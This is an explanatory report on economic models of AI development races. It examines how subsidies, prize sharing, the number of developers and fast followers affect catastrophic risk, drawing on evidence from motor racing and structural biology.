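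For moderate subsidies, the best choice depends on θ. In the comparison, one developer gets twice as much performance as the other from the same computing power, and a subsidy halves the price. If higher performance reduces safety only a little, subsidising the weaker developer is better, because it no longer has to skimp on safety to keep up. If higher performance reduces safety a lot, narrowing the gap between the developers makes both take more risk, so subsidising the stronger one is better. At the highest values of θ in the comparison, subsidising neither is best.

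Helping the more cautious developer can also backfire. Its rival may take more risks to catch up, whereas the cautious developer would give up less safety if it fell behind. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the cautious developer is reliably better only when two conditions both hold: its rival thinks safety is far easier to achieve than the cautious developer does, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

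In all these cases, developers can spend the subsidy on performance. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the paper, suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better than a change in price, because developers would have to be safe to get the cheap computing power. The paper leaves analyzing such contracts to later work.

### Safer cars in motor racing

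Motor racing resembles a contest between developers more than ordinary driving does. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007), Sobel and Nesbit looked for risk compensation in NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing series. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), Sobel explains that they could compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as the cars became safer. Researchers studying ordinary driving cannot do this because weather, roads and laws all vary.

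Sobel and Nesbit's data cover races from 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). A 10 percent improvement in car safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving. To check that the result did not come from drivers who entered only a few races, they looked separately at five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty. These drivers also had more accidents as their cars became safer.

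Total injuries still fell. Suppose the improvement makes an accident 10 percent less likely to injure the driver, and 2 percent more reckless driving causes 2 percent more accidents. Injuries then fall by 8.2 percent instead of 10, an offset fraction of about 0.2.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied NASCAR's later rule requiring drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. They compared races and found more accidents after the rule, along with more danger to spectators and pit crews. Econlib quotes their conclusion that the restraint almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers, so the drivers kept nearly all of the benefit despite the additional accidents.

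An AI developer could shift danger to others in a similar way. Suppose a technique protects the developer from lawsuits and lost customers but does little to prevent a wider disaster. The developer then has less to fear and can take more risks, while the public bears the extra danger without the protection.

A weakness of Pope and Tollison's evidence is that the rule can have changed very little in NASCAR's top series. The Washington Times (2001) reported that 42 of the 43 drivers in that series already wore a restraint regularly when NASCAR announced the rule in October 2001. A rise in accidents after the rule may therefore have had another cause. NASCAR acted after a string of fatal crashes over 17 months, which may have made drivers unusually careful for a time.

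Such caution can fade quickly. Building Speed reports that when Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, motor insurance claims fell by 40 percent for six weeks and then returned to normal. If NASCAR drivers also relaxed as time passed after the deaths, accidents would have risen with or without the restraint.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that Formula One safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. That is an offset fraction of about 1, compared with about 0.2 in the earlier NASCAR study. The two sports differ in their cars, tracks and dangers as well as their prizes, and neither study varies the prize, so we cannot attribute the gap to reward structure. Research on prize money and accidents gives better evidence of the effect of reward structure.

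Racing drivers also bear much of the danger they create, whereas an AI developer shares the harm of a disaster with everybody else. The racing studies support the claim that competitors respond to safer equipment, but they are a poor guide to how large the response would be in AI.

### Safety work that also raises performance

AI safety work may make a system more capable, whereas a head restraint does not make a car faster. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, can make the model both more reliable and more useful. Such a technique can add to the danger by helping a developer build a more powerful system, and also by making the developer comfortable releasing one, which is risk compensation.

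The second effect weakens the claim that reckless developers have to keep the benefit of a safety improvement. Modeling Cooperation notes that its model leaves out the possibility that safety work raises the performance ceiling. If it does, Modeling Cooperation expects reckless developers to give back some of the gain, though probably less than developers far below the ceiling would.

The two-developer example suggests that this depends on how far the ceiling moves. Suppose the winner takes everything, the ceiling starts at 0.5, and θ rises from 1 to 1.2. If the ceiling stays at 0.5, the risk falls from 22 to 16 percent. If the same research raises the ceiling by 10 percent, the risk falls only to 19 percent, and with a 20 percent rise it stays at 22 percent. Any larger rise makes the race more dangerous than before the research. At a prize share of 0.25, the developers are below the ceiling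 in all these cases, so the risk stays at 12 percent.

If customers prefer safe systems, safety work that raises performance can also reduce the temptation to cut safety, so its overall effect is hard to predict.

Some safety work measures danger without reducing it. In the one-developer model with k = 1 and S = 2, a developer that believes its safety technology is twice as good as it is chooses a capability of 3 and runs a 78 percent risk. An accurate evaluation would lead it to cut its capability to 1, lowering the risk to 39 percent. The developer has no reason to offset this gain by raising capability again, because the evaluation has made capability look more dangerous. But if the developer had thought its technology was only half as good as it was, an accurate evaluation would have led it to take more risk.

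## How many developers compete, and whose failures cause the disaster

When a reward supports several developers, they build several systems, and any of them could cause a disaster. If each system independently has a 90 percent chance of being safe, the chance of no disaster falls to 73 percent with three systems and 59 percent with five. This added risk is the main drawback of sharing a prize. For two systems together to be as safe as one that is 90 percent safe, each must be about 95 percent safe, so sharing would have to roughly halve the danger of each system.

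A reward for the runner-up may also tempt more developers to enter. How much harm the added developers do depends on how each system's safety affects the chance of a disaster.

### Three rules for whose safety counts

Suppose a careful developer's system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and a hasty rival's has a 60 percent chance. The table gives the chance of no disaster under three rules.

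| Rule | If the careful developer wins | If the hasty developer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's safety counts | 90% | 60% |
| The winner's safety counts for three quarters, the loser's for one quarter | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| The least safe system decides | 60% | 60% |

The rule that only the winner can cause a disaster suits a technology that is dangerous only in use, if the winner keeps everyone else from using it. If developers run risky tests during the race, the loser's precautions matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the space race as an example of a race with several tests, since the United States failed in one satellite launch before it succeeded.

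When all the systems could fail for the same reason, the chance of disaster depends only on the least safe one. Teller, for example, feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Whether a bomb of a certain size could do that didn't depend on which country built it, so a second country's bomb of that size added no danger of this kind. When systems fail for unrelated reasons, a second system adds danger. The chance of no disaster in the numerical example would then be 54 percent, lower than under any rule in the table.

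### When the loser supplies part of the safety

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their race model by letting both sides' precautions count. Total safety becomes

γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety

where γ runs from 1, the winner-only rule, down to 0.5, where both count equally.

Each developer then invests less in safety. Suppose neither knows its own capability, so each expects to win half the time. An extra unit of precaution raises total safety by γ if the developer wins, and a safe victory is worth 1 to it. If it loses, the same unit raises total safety by only 1 − γ, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. The average benefit is

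½ × [γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)] = ½ × [1 − e(1 − γ)]

Extra safety still lowers a developer's chance of winning by as much as before. Each developer therefore chooses the safety level it would choose under the winner-only rule multiplied by 1 − e(1 − γ), up to a maximum of full safety. Economists call this a public-good problem, because part of the benefit of each developer's care goes to its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare it to air pollution. Since 1985, states have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions, and a state keeps more of the benefit from cutting sulphur.

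The next table uses the formula to give the chance of disaster in a race that the best performer is certain to win, with a capability range, μ, of 1.

| Winner and loser receive | Only the winner's safety counts | Winner's counts for three quarters | Both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 75 and 25 | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 67 and 33 | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |

If sharing the market also brings the loser's system into use, a 75/25 split may not reduce the risk of disaster, which is 50 percent, the same as when the winner takes everything and only its system runs. A two-to-one split still halves the risk. These figures probably understate the risk, because the formula averages the two systems' safety levels and so ignores the added danger of running a second system. If the systems could fail independently, the safety choices behind the 50 percent figure in the last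 column would give a 75 percent chance of disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that when each developer knows only its own capability and enmity is below 1, weak developers become more careful, because they will probably lose and their precautions still count. Moderately strong developers then take the most risk, and since they win more often than weak ones, the total danger rises. When developers know each other's capabilities, risk in the simulations again rises steadily as the loser's precautions count for more. If the race is also highly decisive, even low enmity can make it extremely dangerous, so the prize may have to be divided almost equally.

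### When the least safe system decides

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies the least-safe rule. Each developer chooses how much to restrict its system. Looser restrictions make the system stronger, but if any developer crosses a hidden danger threshold, everyone suffers the disaster. If nobody does, each developer's chance of winning follows the ratio form.

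Polborn sets the loss from a disaster at 1 and the value of winning at v, which may differ between developers. A v of 0.1 means a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good. Losing without a disaster is worth 0.

All developers choose the same restrictions in any equilibrium in which none of them randomises. The developer with the loosest restrictions determines how likely a disaster is, so a developer with tighter ones can relax them to the same level and become stronger without adding to the risk. It will do so even if it cares very little about winning.

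The common level depends only on the developer that values winning most. Others might prefer tighter restrictions, but they cannot make anyone safer by holding back alone. Under this rule, making a cautious developer more cautious changes nothing, but reducing what the developer that values winning most would gain from it can lower the risk for everyone.

Polborn considers a case in which the danger rises in proportion to looseness. Let r be the chance of disaster, N the number of developers and m decisiveness. Suppose all developers are at the same level and the most eager one loosens its restrictions by 1 percent.

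1. The chance of disaster rises by 1 percent of r. A disaster would cost the developer 1, plus the v / N that it expected to win.
2. Its chance of winning rises by m(N − 1) / N² percentage points. Winning is worth v, provided there is no disaster.
3. The gain and the loss balance when

r / (1 − r) = m · v · (N − 1) / [N · (N + v)]

At v = 0.1, two developers run a 6.7 percent risk when m is 3 and a 42 percent risk when m is 30. Polborn proves that for any positive v, everyone drops all restrictions once decisiveness is high enough. This result can fail if loosening restrictions costs money, because developers then have another reason to stop loosening them. In that case, developers that value victory much less than the others may also choose a safer level of restriction.

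Dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium, because a developer that held back alone would lose ground without preventing a disaster. Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium, following Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 argument that people naturally settle on the best one when the smallest contribution decides the result for everyone. Hirshleifer also found that people contribute fairly well in such situations. For example, one low section of a sea wall lets the water in, and nobody gains by owning that section. Competition between AI developers undermines such cooperation, because a developer with low safety has a better chance of winning.

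Engineers may not know where the threshold is. Polborn recalls an American hydrogen bomb test that produced two and a half times the calculated yield, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one of the fuel's lithium isotopes would contribute little.

### Why models disagree about the number of developers

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, adding developers usually increases the danger. Polborn instead finds that the risk is highest with two developers, as long as the most eager one values winning no more than avoiding disaster. The table shows the lowest risk that developers can sustain in the example above, with v = 0.1.

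| Developers | m = 3, Polborn's formula | m = 3, allowing for large jumps | m = 30, Polborn's formula | m = 30, allowing for large jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21% | 34% |

The formula covers only small changes, but a large change may benefit a developer when a small one does not. With ten developers at m = 30, a developer that loosens its restrictions by 10 percent raises its chance of winning from 10 to 66 percent, while the risk of disaster rises only from 21 to 23 percent. That is worth doing even at v = 0.1, so the risk could not stay at 21 percent. Polborn's proofs include the condition that rules out such jumps, but the worked formula omits it. Risk still falls as developers join, though much less than the formula predicts.

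The risk falls as more developers compete because a small improvement is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, while each developer's own loss from a disaster stays nearly the same. The result reverses when the prize is large. If victory is worth four times the loss from a disaster and m is 1, the risk rises from 25 percent with two developers to 28 percent with three. A disaster then also takes away a valuable chance of winning, and that chance shrinks as rivals join, so each developer has less to lose.

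New developers may also be more eager to win than the existing ones. At m = 3, if a third developer with v = 0.5 joins two with v = 0.1, the risk rises from 6.7 to 22 percent. Polborn concludes that a diverse field is not necessarily harmful, but a larger field is more likely to contain someone who badly wants to win.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, reach a less favourable result in a later model. When more firms split a fixed pool of resources, the industry shifts some of it from safety to speed, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is more likely to be disastrous if it arrives.

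An invented example separates the effect of adding a rival from the effect of splitting the pool. Suppose each developer's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and the winner's chance of being safe is its safety spending divided by 60. A developer earns something only if it wins and is safe.

| Industry | Each spends on speed | Each spends on safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
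| Two developers with 30 each | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| Three developers with 20 each | 8 | 12 | 80% |
| Three developers with 30 each | 12 | 18 | 70% |

If the third developer brings its own resources, stronger competition raises the risk by 3 percentage points. If it takes resources from the other two, the risk rises by 13 points, mostly because each developer has less to spend on safety. A new laboratory that raises new money to buy additional chips is closer to the first case, and one that hires its staff from existing laboratories is closer to the second.

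Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. Above it, firms still race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, as in the suicide region described earlier. Dziuda explains that a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Suppose a safe victory is worth 100, every firm loses 200 in a disaster, and each firm's system has a 60 percent chance of being safe. Winning is then worth 60 − 80 = −20 on average. A firm that lets its rival win expects −80, so it still prefers to win. If competition were weaker and each system had a 75 percent chance of being safe, winning would be worth 75 − 50 = 25. Above the critical size, firms would benefit from a rule that restrained all of them, which is one reason an AI company might both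 race and call for regulation.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because firms can then pursue both speed and safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

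In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own computing power. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least the amount in the second column.

| Developers | Reduction required for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
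| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The increase occurs because each developer has more rivals from whom it can take the prize, and because its own system accounts for a smaller part of the danger. The second reason follows from an assumption that the industry's total danger at any given pace is the same however many developers there are. Adding a fourth developer therefore makes each of the other three systems less dangerous, which is hard to justify if the systems can fail separately.

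Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. Competition for the prize then adds 6.8 percent a month to the required reduction with two developers, 7.5 with three, 7.2 with four and 6.8 with five. This effect peaks at three because each new developer also has a stake that a catastrophe would destroy, so the winner's prize becomes a smaller part of what the industry could lose.

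With more than three developers, each may therefore slow down slightly, but there are more systems that could fail. A fourth developer would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 84 percent if nobody changed pace. In Gan's simulations with one to five developers, total risk rises with each added developer, even after developers adjust their pace. These numerical results don't prove that the pattern holds in other cases.

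Polborn's result assumes that another system adds no danger unless it is less restricted than the rest, and that no developer values victory more than it fears disaster. Either assumption may fail for AI. The first is plausible if every laboratory uses the same flawed method to control its systems, but less plausible for stolen models, careless operators or faults in one company's training. Gan's fixed hazard for each developer describes those dangers better.

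### Whether a second prize attracts entrants

Paying the runner-up makes a contest more attractive to a weaker developer, but not necessarily to a newcomer as able as its rival. If two equal developers compete for 100, each expects 50 whether the winner takes everything or the prize is split 75/25. A developer with only a 10 percent chance of winning expects 10 in the first case and 30 in the second, so if competing costs 20, it enters only when the prize is split. Such weak entrants may take more risk than the leader.

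Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a different conclusion about entry. They model an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research whether it wins or not. Team i's chance of success is

aᵢ · xᵢ / (bᵢ + total spending)

where xᵢ is its spending, aᵢ is the best chance its technology allows, and bᵢ is the difficulty of the research. Success is not certain, and every team may fail. The teams try to maximize their chance of success, subject to not losing money on average.

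Suppose success is worth 100, each unit of spending costs 1, and b is 10 for both teams. The value of a is 0.5 for Team A and 0.4 for Team B. A team breaks even when total spending reaches 100a − b, which is 40 for A and 30 for B. Team A therefore spends 40, and B stays out because it would lose money at any level of spending.

An intermediate prize, for a useful system that falls short of AGI, doesn't change this. Suppose it is worth 20 and each team has at most a 50 percent chance of getting it. The break-even levels rise by 10, to 50 and 40. Team A spends 50, B still stays out, and the chance of AGI rises from 40 to 42 percent. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the prize would improve the quality of research and make public control more urgent. Their verbal claims about entry are inconsistent. They say in one place that an intermediate prize brings more competitors and in another that it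 may reduce their number.

The result that only the strongest team enters depends on the teams' unusual goal. Team A spends until it makes no profit, which leaves nothing for weaker teams. Naudé and Dimitri show that a weaker team may enter if the strongest one maximizes profit instead. In the example without the intermediate prize, if only A maximized profit, A would spend 8 and B would spend 22. If both did, A would spend about 12 and B about 8.

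When teams seek profit, an intermediate prize can attract entrants. In the example, a third team with at best a 27 percent chance of success would enter only if the prize were offered. Teams that sell their work probably care about profit as well as winning, so the finding that weaker teams stay away does not reliably predict the effect of a second prize.

### When entry cancels the benefit of sharing

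The two-developer example used earlier can include more developers. Each system adds its own danger, and with N equal developers

risk of disaster = 1 − exp(−m · π · (N − 1) / 2)

where π is the prize share. The table uses m = 1.

| Developers | π = 1 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 22% | 12% |
| 3 | 63% | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 86% | 63% | 39% |

With two developers, halving the prize share cuts the risk from 39 to 22 percent, but adding one developer brings it back to 39 percent. At π = 0.25, it takes three additional developers to bring the risk back to 39 percent. When the winner takes everything, adding a third developer raises the risk from 39 to 63 percent. About 14 points of that increase come from the extra system and the other 10 from all three developers pushing harder.

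The table keeps the prize share the same as developers join. If a government instead guaranteed each developer 25 and offered the winner another 50, every new developer would add to the total reward and lower π. The risk would then be 22 percent with two developers, 33 percent with three and 39 percent with four, so it would take two new developers to cancel the benefit instead of one. But a guarantee for every developer is more likely to attract new ones. A government could limit entry by paying only developers already competing, although this would protect those developers from new rivals.

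In Gan's race, three developers slow down when the prize share falls from 0.5 to 0.25. By Gan's condition, if two more developers joined and the share stayed at 0.25, all five would go faster than the three did at 0.5. If each newcomer instead brought its own stake, lowering the prize share further, the pace would not return to its original level until there were nine developers.

When each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard, the race stays slower than the original one, but adding developers still brings the danger back. At a prize share of 0.25, the risk is about 63 percent with four developers and more than 70 percent with five, which is close to the 75 percent risk with three developers at a prize share of 0.5.

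A new developer that does not try to win does not necessarily add to the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve outcomes, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. Under Polborn's rule, such a project would lower the risk only if it reduced what the most eager firm gains by loosening its restrictions, because the project's own caution would not make that firm's system safer.

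## Evidence from sport, science and experiments on prize concentration

The models in the earlier sections assume that contestants take less care when they have more to lose by coming second. To test this, researchers need a contest where they can observe both the rewards and the care taken. Structural biology and motor racing nearly meet this requirement. Software scores the quality of each result in structural biology, and motor racing officials publish the prizes and count the laps lost to accidents.

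### What the second team receives

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that keeps it hidden until publication, usually for two to six months. Sometimes two teams upload structures of the same protein, or very similar ones, before either can see the other's work. The team whose structure appears first has "scooped" the other.

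Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races to publish first between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of the projects in their data. The losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning ones, so the winner got about 56 percent of the pair's citations and the loser 44 percent. Many models of scientific competition assume instead that the loser gets nothing.

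When the two structures appeared within a month of each other, the papers received about the same number of citations. When the gap was around eight months, the loser's paper received about half as many as the winner's. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, by contrast, the smallest lead decides everything. The link between delay and citations may partly reflect the losers' own choices, since some teams hurry to publish after losing and others spend longer revising.

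Journal editors create most of the citation gap between winners and losers. Among papers in the same journal, the gap shrinks to about 4 percent, so losers are cited less mainly because they have to publish in less prominent journals. Some journals have tried to narrow the gap. *PLoS Biology*, for example, has a formal policy of considering papers from scientists who have recently been beaten to a result. This works like a prize for the runner-up, but Hill and Stein do not measure whether it makes scientists more careful.

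Reputation also affects how citations are split. A well-known laboratory that beats a little-known one gets 65 percent of them, while a little-known laboratory that beats a well-known one gets only 46 percent.

The main concern with these estimates is that better teams may win more often and would have received more citations anyway. Hill and Stein found that the winner was hard to predict from the teams' records, and that winners still received about 55 percent of the citations when the teams had similar reputations. The estimates also leave out part of the prize, because they count only citations to the competing papers. Scooped scientists received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and the loss was 34 percent for those at the start of their careers.

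The 56–44 split also applies only to teams that had finished their work before a rival published. Among teams still working at that point, the gap in citations was 28 percent. These teams spent on average 1.4 years longer on their projects than teams beaten after finishing. Many added more proteins or studied what the protein does, and some used the winner's structure to help solve their own. Teams that gave up before uploading anything are missing from the data.

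### What scientists expect to lose

Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, asking them to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project, and then that a rival had published the same result in *Science*. The table compares their average answers with what the archive shows. The middle column covers the cases most like the survey scenario: the rival published early in the process, and one of the papers appeared in a top journal.

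| | Archive, all cases | Archive, cases most like the survey | Scientists' expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 21% | 14% | 59% |
| Prize share (π) implied by the citations | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.42 |

The last row divides the difference between the winner's and loser's citations by their total. By this measure, scientists compete in a contest with a prize share of 0.12 but believe it is 0.42. In the two-developer example at m = 1, developers with the same mistaken belief would run a 19 percent risk of disaster instead of 6 percent. Contestants who believe that second place is worth little may therefore take more risk, even when the reward is fairly evenly shared.

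In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*, Hill says that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not". Some of their pessimism may be reasonable. Scientists may count a rival's paper as a scoop when it overlaps with theirs in ways the archive does not record, which would explain part of the gap between 8 and 27 percent. Losing also damages later careers, so it is worse than the citations to one paper suggest.

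### Whether competition lowers quality

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, ask whether the fear of losing makes scientists hurry. In their model, a scientist decides how long to work on a project without knowing how far a rival has got. More time improves the result but makes it more likely that the rival will publish first. The scientist stops when

percentage gain in quality from another month = monthly discount rate + chance that the rival finishes in that month × (winner's credit − loser's credit) ÷ expected credit

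Suppose a scientist has one rival, who may have started at any time from a year earlier to a year later. The rival has a 1 in 24 chance of finishing in the month when the scientist plans to publish. Ignoring the discount rate, if credit is split 56–44, the scientist publishes once another month of work would improve the result by less than 1 percent. With the split that scientists expect, about 71–29, the threshold is 3.5 percent. If second place gets no credit, the threshold is 8.3 percent, so the scientist publishes much sooner.

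A more important discovery brings more credit to both teams, so the protein's importance does not appear in this condition. In the model, importance makes scientists hurry only by attracting more rivals.

To test this, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using facts known before work on it began. They compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones, at the 10th. Their main sample contained 16,215 structures from university and company laboratories. Promising proteins had about a 10 percent chance of a close race, compared with 6 percent for unpromising ones. Scientists finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality scores measure how precise each structure is and how well it fits the experimental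 data, and scientists cannot manipulate them.

Promising proteins might be harder to solve well. Adjusting for protein size reduced the quality gap by only about 10 percent, but proteins can be difficult for other reasons. Hill and Stein therefore also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded programmes that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups have less reason to race, and they published papers on 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories.

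The structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on unpromising ones. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more promising, but by less than at other laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two patterns to competition, which they estimate makes scientists finish promising proteins more than four months sooner and lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider this estimate conservative because the structural-genomics groups may feel some competition too. The estimate assumes that promising proteins are harder by the same amount for both kinds of laboratory, but the structural-genomics groups generally worked on smaller and less studied proteins.

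This is good evidence that competition reduces care, but the comparison varies how likely a rival is, not how credit is divided. The claim that scientists would be more careful if the second team received more credit still depends on the model.

### Prize spreads in motor racing

Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied 28 races and 44 drivers from NASCAR's 1990 motor racing season. They defined the prize spread as the average prize for the top 20 finishers minus the average for everyone else, which ranged from about $8,000 to $22,000 across races. As a sign of recklessness, they counted caution laps, which drivers complete at reduced speed while crews clear the track.

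Across all the races, the prize spread was almost unrelated to the number of caution laps. When Becker and Huselid looked separately at races with very large spreads, above roughly $14,000, each extra $1,000 was associated with about 4.5 more caution laps, an increase of more than 10 percent over the average race. In races with smaller spreads, each extra $1,000 was associated with about 5.5 fewer caution laps. One possible reason for this decrease is that a driver who crashes also loses the chance at a good prize, but Becker and Huselid did not test this.

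The increase at the top is weak evidence that concentrated prizes cause recklessness. All but three of the races had spreads between $8,000 and $13,000, so the result depends on three races at most, and it is significant only at the 10 percent level. Becker and Huselid left out the Daytona race because its prizes and prestige were so much greater than the others'. Including it makes the relationship considerably weaker, even though any tendency for large prizes to cause accidents should have been clearest there.

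Promoters also do not set prizes at random, so the richest races may differ from the rest in their tracks, crowds or prestige. The analysis of caution laps adjusts only for race length.

The evidence that larger prize spreads improve performance is stronger. In NASCAR, the improvement stopped once the spread reached its average value. But the measure of performance combines a driver's finishing position with the winning car's speed. Since one driver can move up only if another moves down, differences between races come mostly from the winning speed, which depends heavily on the track.

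Becker and Huselid therefore checked the result in a second series, the International Motor Sports Association's races for specially built sports cars. Many of these races lasted a fixed time, so the distance covered gave each team's speed. Among 24 teams in 1989 and 1990, each extra $1,000 of prize spread between the top five and the rest was associated with an increase of about 1.9 miles per hour, compared with an average speed of 65. The official records for this series did not include caution periods, so they don't show whether the faster teams also took more risks.

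Becker and Huselid also tested whether the percentage of prize money going to the top finishers mattered once they accounted for the spread in dollars, and found no reliable effect. But the top 20 in NASCAR always received between 69 and 82 percent of the money, so the data cannot show what would happen under a nearly equal split or a winner-take-all prize.

### Experiments

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by assigning the contest's conditions at random. Hill and Stein did this in a survey of 309 structural biologists. They asked some to imagine a project with less than a 10 percent chance of a rival, and others to imagine one with more than a 90 percent chance. On average, the first group said they would finish in 17 months and the second group said 11.

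Both groups also said which of six checks they would do before submitting the paper, such as repeating the main experiments or reviewing the computer code. Scientists who expected a rival scored 3.4 percent lower on this list. The drop was between 5 and 10 percent for repeating key experiments and running additional ones, which are probably the slowest checks.

The scientists planned to save about a third of the time while giving up few of the checks. They may have expected to work harder or put off other projects. They may also have been reluctant to admit they would cut corners, in which case the survey understates the loss of care. Hill and Stein then put the same questions to scientists in other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology. Competition shortened the planned time in every field and reduced the planned checks in nearly all of them. Only 8,237 of the almost 100,000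 people contacted completed the survey, and they may not be typical.

Like the protein data, this experiment varies the chance of having a rival but not the prize. Laboratory tournaments can vary the prize, and those that Fernández Domingos and Han reviewed often suggest that people take more risks when the prize is close to winner-take-all. They also found that falling behind drives unsafe development in an idealised AI race. This result is closer to models in which a lagging developer gambles than to models in which it gives up.

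### The missing shared disaster

In structural biology and motor racing, one contestant's risk-taking does not put every contestant's reward at risk. If a scientist publishes a poor structure, a rival can still publish a better one. A reckless driver may put several others out of a race, but the promoter still pays the prizes. These studies therefore provide evidence about the attraction of coming first, which is one part of a developer's decision, but little about how strongly the prospect of a shared disaster would restrain contestants. We cannot use them to estimate how much catastrophic risk an AI race would settle at.

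Hill and Stein also found that later teams in structural biology usually recovered most of the quality lost to rushing by solving the same protein again. They estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving rushed structures, at about $120,000 per repeat. Developers could correct many faults in AI systems in the same way, at a cost to themselves and their customers, but they would have no chance to do so after a large enough disaster.

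The findings about expectations probably apply to AI more directly, because contestants must decide how much care to take before they know what second place will bring. Hill and Stein suggest that better information about how much scientists actually lose by coming second could ease the pressure on them. Such information would help in AI only if developers also overestimate that loss. If they underestimate it, accurate information would make them race harder.

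## Fast followers and the frontier AI market

A developer that overtakes its rivals in AI may not stay ahead for long because of fast followers, which are developers that match the leader's capability after a short lag and at lower cost. If followers catch up within months, the winner's extra reward is temporary, and developers should accept less risk to win it. Whether they accept less risk depends on what they think they could gain from a short lead.

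### What a temporary lead is worth

Suppose the leader earns a premium of R a year, on top of its ordinary profits, until a follower catches up after L years. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so the developer discounts it at a yearly rate r. The total value is

value of the lead = R × (1 − e^(−rL)) / r

If the premium is 100 a year and the discount rate r is 10 percent, a four-month lead is worth about 33, a three-year lead about 259, and a permanent lead 1,000.

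The table applies these values to the earlier two-developer example, with m = 1. It assumes each developer also earns an ordinary profit of 20 a year forever, worth 200 today.

| How long the lead lasts | Value of the lead | Prize share (π) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 13 | 0.03 | 1.6% |
| Four months | 33 | 0.08 | 3.7% |
| Seven months | 57 | 0.12 | 6.0% |
| One year | 95 | 0.19 | 9.2% |
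| Three years | 259 | 0.39 | 18% |
| Forever | 1,000 | 0.71 | 30% |

Fast followers make this race safer only if second place still earns reasonably good profits. Shortening the lead from three years to four months would cut the risk from 18 to 4 percent if ordinary profits stayed the same. But followers also push prices down. If ordinary profits fell from 20 a year to 2, each developer would have only 20 to lose in a disaster, besides its chance of the premium. The prize share for a four-month lead would then be 0.45 and the risk 20 percent, slightly higher than with a three-year lead and profits of 20 a year.

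### Why short leads may not calm the race

Fast followers keep developers close in performance, and a small lead changes the odds of winning most when rivals are nearly level. Each cut in safety may therefore raise a developer's chance of winning by more, even though winning is worth less.

Each new generation of models also restarts the contest. Suppose two equal developers could compete once for a permanent premium worth 1,000, or every four months for a premium worth 33 that lasts until the next contest. Either way, each expects to earn 700 in total, of which 500 comes from premiums. Suppose also that cutting tests raises a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. In the single contest, the cut adds 100 to the developer's expected earnings, so the developer would accept up to 12.5 percentage points of extra risk. In one of the short contests, the cut adds only about 3, so the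 developer would accept just under half a percentage point.

But there are 30 short contests in ten years. A developer that accepted just under half a percentage point of added risk in each would add about 13 percent in total, roughly as much as in the single contest. Short leads may therefore spread the danger over many releases without reducing it much, though developers would have a chance to notice warning signs between releases.

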